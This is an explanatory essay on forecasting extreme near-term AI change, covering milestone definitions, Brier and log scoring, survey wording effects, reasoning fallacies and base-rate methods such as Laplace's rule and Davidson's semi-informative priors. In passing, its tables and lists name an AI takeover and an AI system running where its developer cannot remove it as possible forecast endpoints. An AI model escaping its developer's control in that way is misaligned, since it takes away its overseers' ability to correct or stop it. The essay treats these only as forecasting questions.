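# Forecasting extreme near-term change from AI without overreacting

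## What is being forecast, and what counts as overreacting

Artificial intelligence (AI) forecasters try to put dates and probabilities on what AI will be able to do and how it will affect the rest of the world. They include academics, AI companies, tournament forecasters and bloggers. They still disagree with one another, but their estimates have moved from the middle of the century towards the near term over the past five years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND.

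Two forecasts from 2026 give dates that are far apart. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written in November for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which loosely means AI as capable as people in all areas. That median comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of AI experts, surveyed in April and May.

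The 2050 figure is the median date for AGI if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. A typical panelist therefore gives AGI by 2050 roughly a 40% chance, half of 80%, though this is approximate because the two medians may come from different people. The definition is also demanding. The system must be on the market and outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour.

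A superhuman AI researcher only has to master one line of work inside one company, so the difference in what is being forecast explains part of the 23-year gap, but not all of it. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028, whereas the panel's answers imply about a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2039. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisation, often reach very different conclusions.

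Outsiders cannot settle this by inspecting the evidence. Four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic and concluded that development there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data. It also describes OpenAI research that had richer data and found only a small increase on a similar measure.

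### The milestones

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale, for example by making much of the workforce unemployable or doubling the rate of technological progress. The philosopher Toby Ord uses a threshold of this kind in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* because most plans need to produce results before that point, and plans that mature later are likely to be seriously disrupted.

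*AGI* has no agreed definition, so a forecast that uses the word means little until one knows which definition the forecaster had in mind. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work", while the Institute's panel answered the much stricter version above. The choice of definition can affect a forecast more than everything else combined. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These dates are 69 years apart, though a newspaper might treat the two phrases as synonyms. Ord thinks the term is still useful despite being vague. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot name the step at which they entered it, but they were still right to rope themselves together beforehand.

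A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) is AI so good at AI research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides progress toward a SAR into two parts. The first is an automated coder, which can replace a project's whole coding staff. The second is "research taste", meaning skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. A SAR has as much research taste as the top human researcher. Forecasters watch this milestone because a SAR could work on its own successors, which might then arrive much faster, though this is disputed. In the Project's simulations, the process sometimes takes months and sometimes stalls until more computing power arrives.

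*Top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI) matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Ryan Greenblatt introduced the term in 2024, in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*. He later explained that he means an AI one would strictly prefer to hire over any human expert, ignoring narrow job-specific experience. TED-AI is probably a higher capability level than SAR, since an AI could be a superb AI researcher and still be poor at other tasks, such as reading engineering drawings.

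SAR and TED-AI are claims about what a system can do, while transformative AI is a claim about how society changes as a result. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: a capability exists somewhere, companies and the public put it to use, and society measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades after adopting electricity to show sector-wide productivity gains. But ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, so the old lags may not hold. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

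### Why one to five years is a special span

Forecasting the near term, meaning the next one to five years from December 2026, calls for different habits than forecasting 2060. Someone with a thirty-year forecast can review the evidence every January, change their mind a dozen times, and still have most of the span left to act in, while someone with a two-year forecast gets only one or two reviews. Forethought's essay warns against waiting for certainty, because Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to lift until the events are upon us, when only knee-jerk responses remain. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about institutions. If the big changes come before 2030, a government that reviews the state of AI once a year could complete its review too late to guide the choices it was meant to inform.

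Some plans cannot be postponed. A doctorate, a new organisation or a major change of career brings results only after years, and Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real impact. A student offered a doctoral place for autumn 2027 has to reply in the spring. Turning it down "until things are clearer" is also a decision, and it leaves the student worse off if 2032 looks much like today.

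The short span has one advantage, which is that the forecaster finds out fairly soon how the forecast did.

### Probability and how to score it

A probability is easiest to grasp as a price. Somebody who gives an event 20% should be equally willing to buy or to sell, for 20 cents, a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens. In a bookmaker's language that is odds of 4 to 1 against. The price is useful for testing oneself: a person who says "20%" but would never buy the ticket at 10 cents does not believe 20%. (For transformative AI the bet has to stay imaginary, as money may be worth something quite different to the winner.)

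Suppose it rains in some town on 27 days out of 90. The *base rate*, how often events of a given kind have happened, is 30%, and it is the natural starting probability for a day about which one knows nothing else. A lazy forecaster announces 30% every morning. She has perfect *calibration*, because rain follows on 30% of the days to which she gave 30%. She is also no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Her colleague studies the radar, says 70% on 30 of the days and 10% on the other 60, and it rains on 21 of the former and 6 of the latter. His calibration is perfect too, but his forecasts also have *resolution*: they separate the days when it rains from the days when it doesn't. (Forecasters also say that a question "resolves" when the answer becomes known, which is a different use of the word.)

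To compare the two in one number one needs a scoring rule. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known one, in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), at a time when his profession had been arguing over how to grade forecasts for more than half a century. For yes-or-no events the modern form is

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − xᵢ)²

where n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and xᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A single 20% forecast scores (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if nothing happens and (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event occurs. Saying 50% to everything earns 0.25 whatever happens. Over the 90 days the lazy forecaster averages 0.21 and the radar-watcher 0.13, and since both have perfect calibration the whole difference is resolution. The encyclopedia article *Scoring rule* sets out the general result: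 such a score splits into the inherent uncertainty of the events, a penalty for poor calibration and a credit for resolution.

The logarithmic score for one forecast, as the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) gives it, is

Log score = −[x ln p + (1 − x) ln(1 − p)]

with ln the natural logarithm and lower again better. (Some writers flip the sign, so that higher is better.) The 20% forecast now scores −ln 0.8 = 0.22 if nothing happens and −ln 0.2 = 1.61 if the event occurs. The two rules part company near certainty. When an event happens that a forecaster had put at 1%, the Brier score is 0.98; at 0.1% it would have been 0.998, hardly any worse. The log scores are 4.6 and 6.9, and they climb without limit as the stated probability approaches zero. Anyone tempted to call a near-term upheaval "basically impossible" risks far more under the log rule.

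Both rules are *proper*, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define as meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. The Brier case takes one line. If someone believes p and announces q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the last term vanishes only when q equals p. The obvious simpler rule, scoring the plain gap between forecast and outcome, fails this test. A person who believes 20% would expect a score of 0.32 by saying so and 0.20 by saying zero. A rule like that would train people to round every modest risk down to nothing, and every likely one up to a certainty.

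### Errors in belief and errors in action

"Overreacting" covers two mistakes. One is moving a probability further than the evidence warrants, for instance from 10% to 80% because of one alarming podcast, and the other is changing one's life more than the probability and the stakes warrant. Underreacting in either way is just as much an error. Someone can make one mistake without the other, because a probability alone does not determine what to do. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist can accept identical forecasts and choose differently, since they have different goals and options.

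The table takes four imaginary people and one question, whether transformative AI will arrive by the end of 2028.

| | Acts sensibly | Acts rashly |
|---|---|---|
| Sober probability (10%) | Stays in her job, saves somewhat more, looks at the forecast again in six months | Quits a degree one term before the end because "it might all be pointless" |
| Alarming probability (60%) | Finishes the degree, leans towards work that is useful either way, keeps an emergency fund | Empties his pension and borrows heavily, expecting that the debts will never fall due |

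The borrower's actions are an overreaction even if his 60% is right, because he still has a 40% chance of reaching 2029 with no pension and a lot of debt. The student who quits has given up a nearly finished qualification over a probability that many experts would find unremarkable. An alarming forecast isn't necessarily mistaken, and whether 60% is an overreaction in belief depends on the evidence for it.

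The table leaves out the mistake of doing too little. Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts also find "no eruption" credible. The mayor may fully accept the 20% estimate, but he fails to act on it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz draws a similar line in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He puts a SAR in 2027 at under 50%, though not far under, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence in 2027 as their baseline scenario instead of a possibility. He also criticizes plans that need more time than 2027 may allow and plans that have no fallback if nothing decisive happens that year, though someone could make either mistake even with a reasonable probability estimate.

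If a year passes without extreme change from AI, that is only weak evidence that a 20% forecast was an overreaction, because the forecast already implied an 80% chance of a quiet year. A 2% forecast implied a 98% chance, so an onlooker who began with no preference between the two forecasters should now favour the one who said 2% by only about 55 to 45. The quiet year would be much stronger evidence against a 90% forecast, which gave it only a 10% chance. A long run of misses also matters. If someone gives 20% to each of ten unrelated events and none of them happens, the chance of that under good calibration is about 11%, which is some reason to doubt the forecaster's calibration.

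The most likely year in a forecast can still be unlikely, but the public tends to read a named year as a promise. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo's earlier probability distribution for TED-AI, which Ord reproduces, peaks in 2028 but gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Ord expects some people to dismiss Kokotajlo and his colleagues once 2027 passes without superhuman AI, partly because so many media outlets reported the scenario as a precise prediction.

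A 2027 without a SAR would count more heavily against Lifland and colleagues, who now call a SAR in that year likely. But they assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so their forecast could remain untested if companies or governments hold development back.

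## Stating the question so that it can be answered

"AI is about to change everything" can never turn out false, because it doesn't specify a deadline, how much has to change, or a person or publication to judge the outcome. A forecaster who wants to learn from the outcome has to specify all three. "The US Bureau of Labor Statistics will report unemployment above 10% for some month before 2029" does so, but it may still be the wrong question, because a banking crisis could push unemployment that high without any help from AI. The forecaster can add "because of AI", but the question then needs a different judge, because the Bureau publishes unemployment rates and not their causes. Most questions about AI require a similar compromise between what people want to know and what somebody can check.

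The question should also state any conditions. A person who gives a 40% chance of a SAR by the end of 2029 should say whether she assumes, as Lifland and colleagues do, that nobody deliberately slows development. She shouldn't assume this when planning her own life, since she will have to live with a slowdown if one happens.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because the first term makes people ask what the AI is human-level at and how anyone would measure that.

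### What the clock counts down to

Mowshowitz lists six possible endpoints for an AI timeline: an AI system with particular capabilities, an impact on the physical world, a point of no return after which human decisions no longer matter, AI doing AI research without human involvement, a visible AI takeover, and everyone's death. These could be years apart, and some might never happen. The point of no return is the hardest to turn into a question because it could pass unnoticed. His list leaves out losing one's job, which is what many people are asking about.

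The table gives one possible question for each of five countdowns.

| Countdown to | A question somebody could settle | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A capability in a laboratory | By the end of 2028, will METR report an AI system that completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person a month? | METR may have no tasks that long |
| Automation of AI research | By the end of 2027, will Anthropic or OpenAI report that AI does most of its research with only high-level supervision? | The company grades itself |
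| Effects on the economy | By the end of 2030, will US labour force participation average below 60% for a year? | Retirements or a recession could cause it |
| Loss of human control | By the end of 2028, will a government confirm that an AI system ran for a week on computers from which its developer could not remove it? | The worst cases might stay hidden |
| Harm to oneself | By the end of 2029, will the forecaster's income have halved for at least six months, mainly because of AI? | The forecaster is also the judge |

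Small changes to the threshold matter a great deal in the row on AI research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in the work, to AL5, where it is fully autonomous. Anthropic estimates that over 90% of its research and development work has reached at least AL3, "AI collaborates". But the share that AI completed with only high-level human supervision was 26% in August 2026, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). "AI does most of the research at Anthropic" is therefore true or false depending on what "does" means. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for each workday of human labour, but this ratio doesn't measure how much the agents achieve.

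### What happens after the milestone

Two people can agree on when AGI will arrive and still expect very different lives afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster, argues on her blog Planned Obsolescence that this difference now accounts for much of the disagreement about AI risk. Many people who aren't especially worried also expect AGI soon, but they think AI will take a very long time to transform the real world.

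Cotra asks how fast technology would advance if, in 2028, AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. She measures this by how many years of progress, at the old human pace, those fields would make in each calendar year. On a "fast takeoff" view, AI improves itself for some months and then produces centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or even days. On the view that specialists call slow, AI first has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines, so the world takes a few years to become unrecognisable. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect neither, and think that automating science might speed up progress modestly or merely keep it from stalling.

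"Will there be an intelligence explosion?" is much easier to judge when the question specifies both a condition and an amount of speed-up. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey of AI researchers in which the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of machines surpassing humans at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. A pilot study in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) asked a narrower question that specifies both, whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made in the six from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters put the chance at 18% in scenarios where AI beats human researchers on month-long projects.

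Economists seem to lean towards the slow view. Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI* describes a study in which economists considered a "rapid progress" scenario for 2030, with AI that completes years of research in days and shows as much agency as a chief executive. Even in that scenario, they expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force, compared with about 61.9% now. That number would seem very strange to someone with Cotra's fast view, but might seem reasonable to someone who expects companies to adopt AI slowly. Arguing about the date of AGI would not resolve their disagreement.

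Definitions of AGI can hide this disagreement. Cotra thinks people who expect AGI within a year or two are more likely than others to mean a mild version of it, which makes the wait between "AGI" and radical superintelligence look longer than it would under a stricter definition.

### How wording moves the answer

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports the latest round, which was answered in December 2024. The date for a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2042, and for "full automation of labour" it was 2098. These dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey.

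The 56-year gap is odd because the two definitions are similar. High-level machine intelligence means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour means that people could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. An occupation looks like a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every occupation. Both questions are also about what is feasible, so slow adoption by employers shouldn't explain the later date.

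The survey team doesn't know why the answers differ so much. *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, which discusses the same gap in an earlier round of the survey, suggests some possible reasons. Only the question about machine intelligence included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The question about labour followed a series of questions about particular occupations, and thinking about real jobs may have reminded people how much those jobs involve. Respondents may also think an occupation is more than a set of tasks. For a lone forecaster, the effect of concrete examples seems the most useful of these explanations because it is easy to test. She can write down a date for "AI can do everything", then think about a plumber, a judge and a nursery teacher, and see whether she still believes it.

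For a horizon of one to five years, the 10% dates matter more than the 50% dates. For the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart give 10% dates of 2027 for high-level machine intelligence (the task-based question) and 2037 for full automation of labour (the occupation-based question). Whether a reader thinks researchers take the near term seriously could therefore depend on which date they see. They are more likely to see the 2027 date, since AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that people have reported the task-based results far more widely than the occupation-based ones. When it pools the two, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

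Forecasts also depend on whether the question fixes the probability or the year. The surveys ask some people for the year in which a milestone will become, for example, 50% likely, and others for the probability that it will arrive by a given year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) combines the two because asking about fixed years tends to produce later dates. Forecasters can test their own consistency by answering both versions. Someone who says "50% by 2030" but the next day, without being reminded of that answer, gives only 25% for the end of 2030 hasn't yet settled on a forecast.

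Wording doesn't always have a large effect. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that four versions of the survey question about human extinction got similar answers in 2023. The gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations is a reason to try a second wording, but it doesn't justify throwing out every survey.

A summary can also misstate the question that people answered. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23% as the probability that experts gave to "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the Institute had asked them what share of their fellow panelists would say that the rapid scenario best matched reality, and it corrected the text after criticism. These are different quantities. A panelist who is certain that 23 out of 100 colleagues will choose "rapid" sees no chance that most of them will. A panelist who sees a 23% chance that everyone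 will choose it, and otherwise expects nobody to, would give the same answer.

### Easy thresholds and hard ones

The forecasting site Metaculus runs a question on the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system has to pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, score at least 90% on a set of puzzles about what pronouns refer to, reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It must also be able to do things such as explain its exam answers, so that four separate programs joined together don't qualify.

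The Forecasting Research Institute sets a much higher standard by using 90th-percentile professionals as its comparison. A machine could pass all of Metaculus's tests and still be unable to run a school or defend a client in court. But the Metaculus question is better in having specific tests, while the Institute relies on most of its panel agreeing that the standard has been met.

Tying a question to specific tests creates other problems. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019, and Metaculus allows the system fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, which is a strange rule for models trained on much of the internet. A detail like this could keep the question open for years, even while AI does mathematics well beyond school level. A forecaster therefore has to read the fine print and consider how much her forecast depends on an administrator's interpretation of the rules rather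 than on progress in AI.

Under a loose enough definition, the event may already have happened. In October 2026, Cybernews, a news site, asked 103 AI researchers about a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said such a system exists.

Alarming words deserve the same scrutiny. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The panel defined a catastrophe as either more than a million deaths or losses of over US$100 billion. Hurricane Katrina did about that much damage, but most readers of the headline will have imagined something closer to the million deaths.

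### Working through a chain

A person who wants to know the risk to her own income can split the question into steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that she gives a 40% chance to a SAR by the end of 2029. If there is a SAR by then, she gives 50% to TED-AI by the same date. If there is TED-AI, she gives 30% to a severe loss of her own income before 2030. The chance of all three is

0.40 × 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.06

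or 6%. The second and third numbers are conditional: each assumes that the previous steps have already happened. They also have to respect the deadline. A SAR that arrives in November 2029 leaves only weeks for everything else, so the 50% has to average over early and late arrivals.

The 6% covers only one route. An employer could replace a translator or a call-centre worker with AI that falls far short of a top expert, and a SAR could speed up ordinary AI products without TED-AI arriving in time. The full calculation divides the future into cases that don't overlap and adds them up. (It ignores the unlikely case of TED-AI without a SAR.)

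| By the end of 2029 | Chance of this case | Chance of severe income loss from AI in this case | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR and TED-AI | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| SAR, no TED-AI | 20% | 15% | 3% |
| No SAR | 60% | 5% | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 12% |

Half of her risk comes from the less dramatic routes, so she would have missed that half if she had stopped at 6%. She might also have concluded that she was safe as long as nobody announced a SAR.

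Adding ten percentage points to each of the three probabilities in the original chain raises the result from 6% to 12%, and subtracting ten from each lowers it to 2.4%. Nobody can estimate them to within ten points, so she would do better to say "somewhere between 2% and 12% by that route" than to defend the 6%.

### The vivid story that seems too likely

Adding a detail to a prediction can never make it more probable, since every future in which both A and B happen is also one in which A happens. People often judge otherwise, an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, an outspoken woman who had cared deeply about social justice as a student. About 85% of respondents thought it more probable that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was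 a bank teller.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group for the probability of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The first group's average estimate was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The invasion made the suspension easier to imagine because it gave a reason for it.

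A month-by-month scenario such as *AI 2027* makes this error easy to make. If a story has ten steps, and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that everything happens as written is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A reader who finds every step believable can easily think the chance is much higher. An implausible step makes the whole story implausible, but it may do little to weaken the broader claim that superhuman AI will arrive soon, because it could arrive in some other way.

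One remedy is to count cases. Tversky and Kahneman found that people made fewer of these errors when asked how many out of 100 people fitted each description. A forecaster can imagine 100 versions of the next three years, count those with a SAR, and then count how many of those also contain a takeover, which can't be more than the first count.

### The long chain that seems too unlikely

Splitting a question into steps can also produce a probability that is far too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists many stages that must all occur, gives each a cautious-sounding probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny one. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him a 50% chance of surviving each, and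 arrived at about 2%. Trump won. Events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but the method is suspect because it can make almost anything look improbable.

Yudkowsky blames three habits. People forget to update on the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four rounds is stronger than anyone thought at the start, so his chance in the fifth should go up. They also hesitate to call any stage 95% or 99% likely, even when it nearly follows from the previous one. And they ignore routes that bypass a stage.

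The income example shows how much the first habit matters. Before assuming anything, the forecaster gives a SAR a 40% chance, TED-AI 20% and severe income loss 12%. Multiplying these gives just under 1%, but the correct answer for the chain is 6%. The product is too low because the 20% for TED-AI already accounts for the chance that there is no SAR, and the 12% for income loss already accounts for the chance that there is neither.

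The trick works equally well in the other direction. Someone could argue that life in 2030 will resemble life today only if AI progress slows, companies adopt it cautiously, governments avoid an arms race, no serious accident occurs and the stock market holds up. If each has a 70% chance, multiplying them gives "normal life" a 17% chance. But normal life could continue without several of those things, and slow progress would make some of the others more likely.

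Long chains are sometimes right, because some outcomes do need many things to go a certain way. The label "multiple-stage fallacy" can become an excuse for not checking whether they will. A forecaster can guard against both trusting a bad chain and dismissing a good one by estimating the final outcome directly before she multiplies the stage probabilities. If her direct estimate is 15% and the chain gives 1%, she should look for a missing route to the outcome or an earlier stage she forgot to condition on, and then ask whether the 15% came from a story she had recently read.

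## Starting from a base rate

A forecaster who suspects that a story has inflated her estimate needs a starting number that doesn't come from the story. She usually starts with a base rate. To find it, she picks a *reference class*, a set of past cases that resemble the new one, and counts how often the event happened in them.

Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that people tend to treat the problem in front of them as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. A forecaster who reasons from the details of her own case takes the *inside view*. A forecaster who takes the *outside view* ignores those details and starts from what happened in similar cases.

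In 1976, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team on a course in judgment and decision-making for Israeli high schools, which the team expected to finish in about two years. He asked one member, Seymour, how other curriculum teams had done. As Kahneman tells it in the McKinsey Quarterly, Seymour estimated that 40% had failed and that the rest had needed seven to ten years. An earlier account, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, puts the chance of failure at one half. Nobody disputed that the figures were relevant, but nobody acted on them. The team finished about eight years later.

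The outside view works best where records of past cases exist. Collins writes in *The outside view* that planners typically overestimate demand for rail projects by 51%, so an official who knows nothing else about a new line can cut a forecast of 15 million passengers to about 10 million. *From Nobel Prize to project management* reports that the American Planning Association recommends the method as a supplement to conventional forecasting.

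Superhuman AI has never arrived, so there are no past cases from which to calculate a base rate. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field also has no resolved forecasts to check a method against. Taking the base rate as zero would be a mistake, because every invention had a base rate of zero before it was invented.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident someone should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all they know is that it has risen every day so far. His answer also works for a run of failures.

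Suppose that AI researchers have the same unknown chance p of success every year, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 1)

By the same reasoning, the chance of n + m failures in a row is 1/(n + m + 1). Dividing this by 1/(n + 1) gives the chance that m further years fail, given that n years already have. The chance of success within those m years is whatever remains:

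1 − (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) = m/(n + m + 1)

AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. That makes 70 years without superhuman AI by December 2026, so the rule gives 3/74, or about 4%, for the next three years. The count could instead start in 2012, when researchers began to turn to deep learning, the training of large neural networks that underlies today's AI. That leaves 14 years without superhuman AI and gives 3/18, or about 17%. For the next five years, the two figures are 7% and 25%.

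The fourfold gap comes entirely from the choice of starting year. The rule gives roughly an even chance that the wait so far will double, so the 50% date is 2041 if we count from 2012 and 2097 if we count from 1956. Starting in 2012 makes sense only if the previous 56 years of failure are almost irrelevant to deep learning's chances. That may be true, but it is an opinion about how AI works, and the outside view was supposed to avoid relying on such opinions.

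The rule also gives the same 4% to every invention that people have tried and failed to make since 1956, including impossible ones.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

The best-known attempt to repair the rule for AI is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy. A *prior* is the probability someone holds before looking at the evidence specific to the case. Davidson imagines a person who has been isolated since 1956, except for a yearly note that lists how much effort went into AI and confirms that nobody has built AGI. He asks what this person should believe about when AGI will be built.

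He mainly objects that Laplace's rule starts out absurdly optimistic. In 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years. The result also depends on the length of each trial. The ten-year figure would have been 83% with two-year trials and 99% with monthly trials.

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials, any of which might succeed, but chooses the chance of success in the first trial himself. If that chance is 1/N, then with his preferred settings the chance of success in m further years, after n years of failure, is

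m/(N + n + m − 1)

Setting N to 2 gives Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value for N is 300, so someone in 1956 would have given AGI an even chance of arriving within about 300 years. The estimate for the three years from December 2026 is 3/372, or 0.8%. Moving the start from 1956 to 2012 raises it only to 0.9%, because someone who expected to wait centuries learns little from a few decades without AGI.

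The starting year now matters much less, but a great deal depends on N. Davidson looks for it in four reference classes:

- He lists 11 ambitious technologies that scientific fields set out to build and eventually did, with a median wait of 75 years. He considers this class the most informative. It gives him 1/300 as a cautious first-year chance and 1/50 as an optimistic one. The caution is partly because a list of successes leaves out the failures.
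- Scientists are now trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies. If he expects fewer than one success every twenty years from all of them together, the chance for each should start below 1/100.
- Developments that transformed work and society have been very rare, which suggests a figure below 1/130.
- Mathematicians solve about one in 170 of their notable open conjectures each year. The data here are the best of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

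He calls all four arguments weak, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100.

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than one in which a few dozen do, so Davidson also counts each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. In another version, he uses each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system to date. Both have grown unusually fast, so the next decade contains more trials than counting years would suggest. His estimates of the probability of AGI by the end of 2036, given that it hadn't arrived by the end of 2020, are as follows.

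| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

His overall estimate is 8%, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. The central estimates, spread evenly over the 16 years, come to roughly 0.8%, 1.5% and 3% for any three years.

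The computing version is the most outdated. Davidson averaged over a conservative case, in which the most expensive training run by 2036 costs $100 million, and an aggressive case, in which it costs $100 billion. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

### Objections to the method

No measurement could settle the value of N in Davidson's model. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, an explainer of the model, calls the approach "useless" because nobody can say what a "first trial" is, let alone how likely it was to succeed. But the formula still shows what someone has to believe to reach a given answer. Davidson concludes that putting the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% mostly requires having expected, before research began, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years. With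 calendar years counted from 1956, no value of N gets the three-year figure above about 4%, so anyone who wants to say 10% has to start the count later, count effort instead of years, or bring in evidence about AI itself.

Another objection is that the chance of success surely wasn't the same in 1957 as it is now. Davidson tried versions in which researchers must make several independent breakthroughs to reach AGI, which makes early success very unlikely. When he kept the chance of success over the first hundred years the same, his estimate rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two breakthroughs and to 6.9% with a hundred. The changes are small because he assumes nothing about how many breakthroughs remain.

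That assumption is also the method's greatest weakness. Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI is to AGI, and he admits that some people will consider this the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought the omission made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, it could easily make them too low.

The estimates also stay the same when the definition changes slightly. Davidson's definition is programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money, which is close to TED-AI. A SAR is probably easier to achieve, but the method can't be used to work out how much higher its probability should be.

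### Jumps in growth and technology

The economist Robin Hanson describes the history of the world economy as a series of growth modes, in which growth sped up enormously with farming and again with industry. He thinks AI could bring the next such change. Two changes in roughly 10,000 years would make the chance of another in any three-year period 0.06%.

Counting every year equally is misleading here because technology advanced so slowly in ancient times. Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, by economic growth, or by technological progress, for which he uses the growth of French income per person. The nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 then count as 139 to 220 modern years. He gets his limit of 1/130 a year by assuming two past transformative developments and weighting by technological progress. That is about 2% over three years, nearly 40 times the figure from counting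 calendar years. But both calculations are based on two cases, and Davidson acknowledges that there may be no past development as large as AGI.

Sudden jumps in particular technologies are much more common. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, expanded until 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a machine's output had been growing by two units a year and then rose by 200 in five years. That would be 100 years of progress in five, a discontinuity of 95 years.

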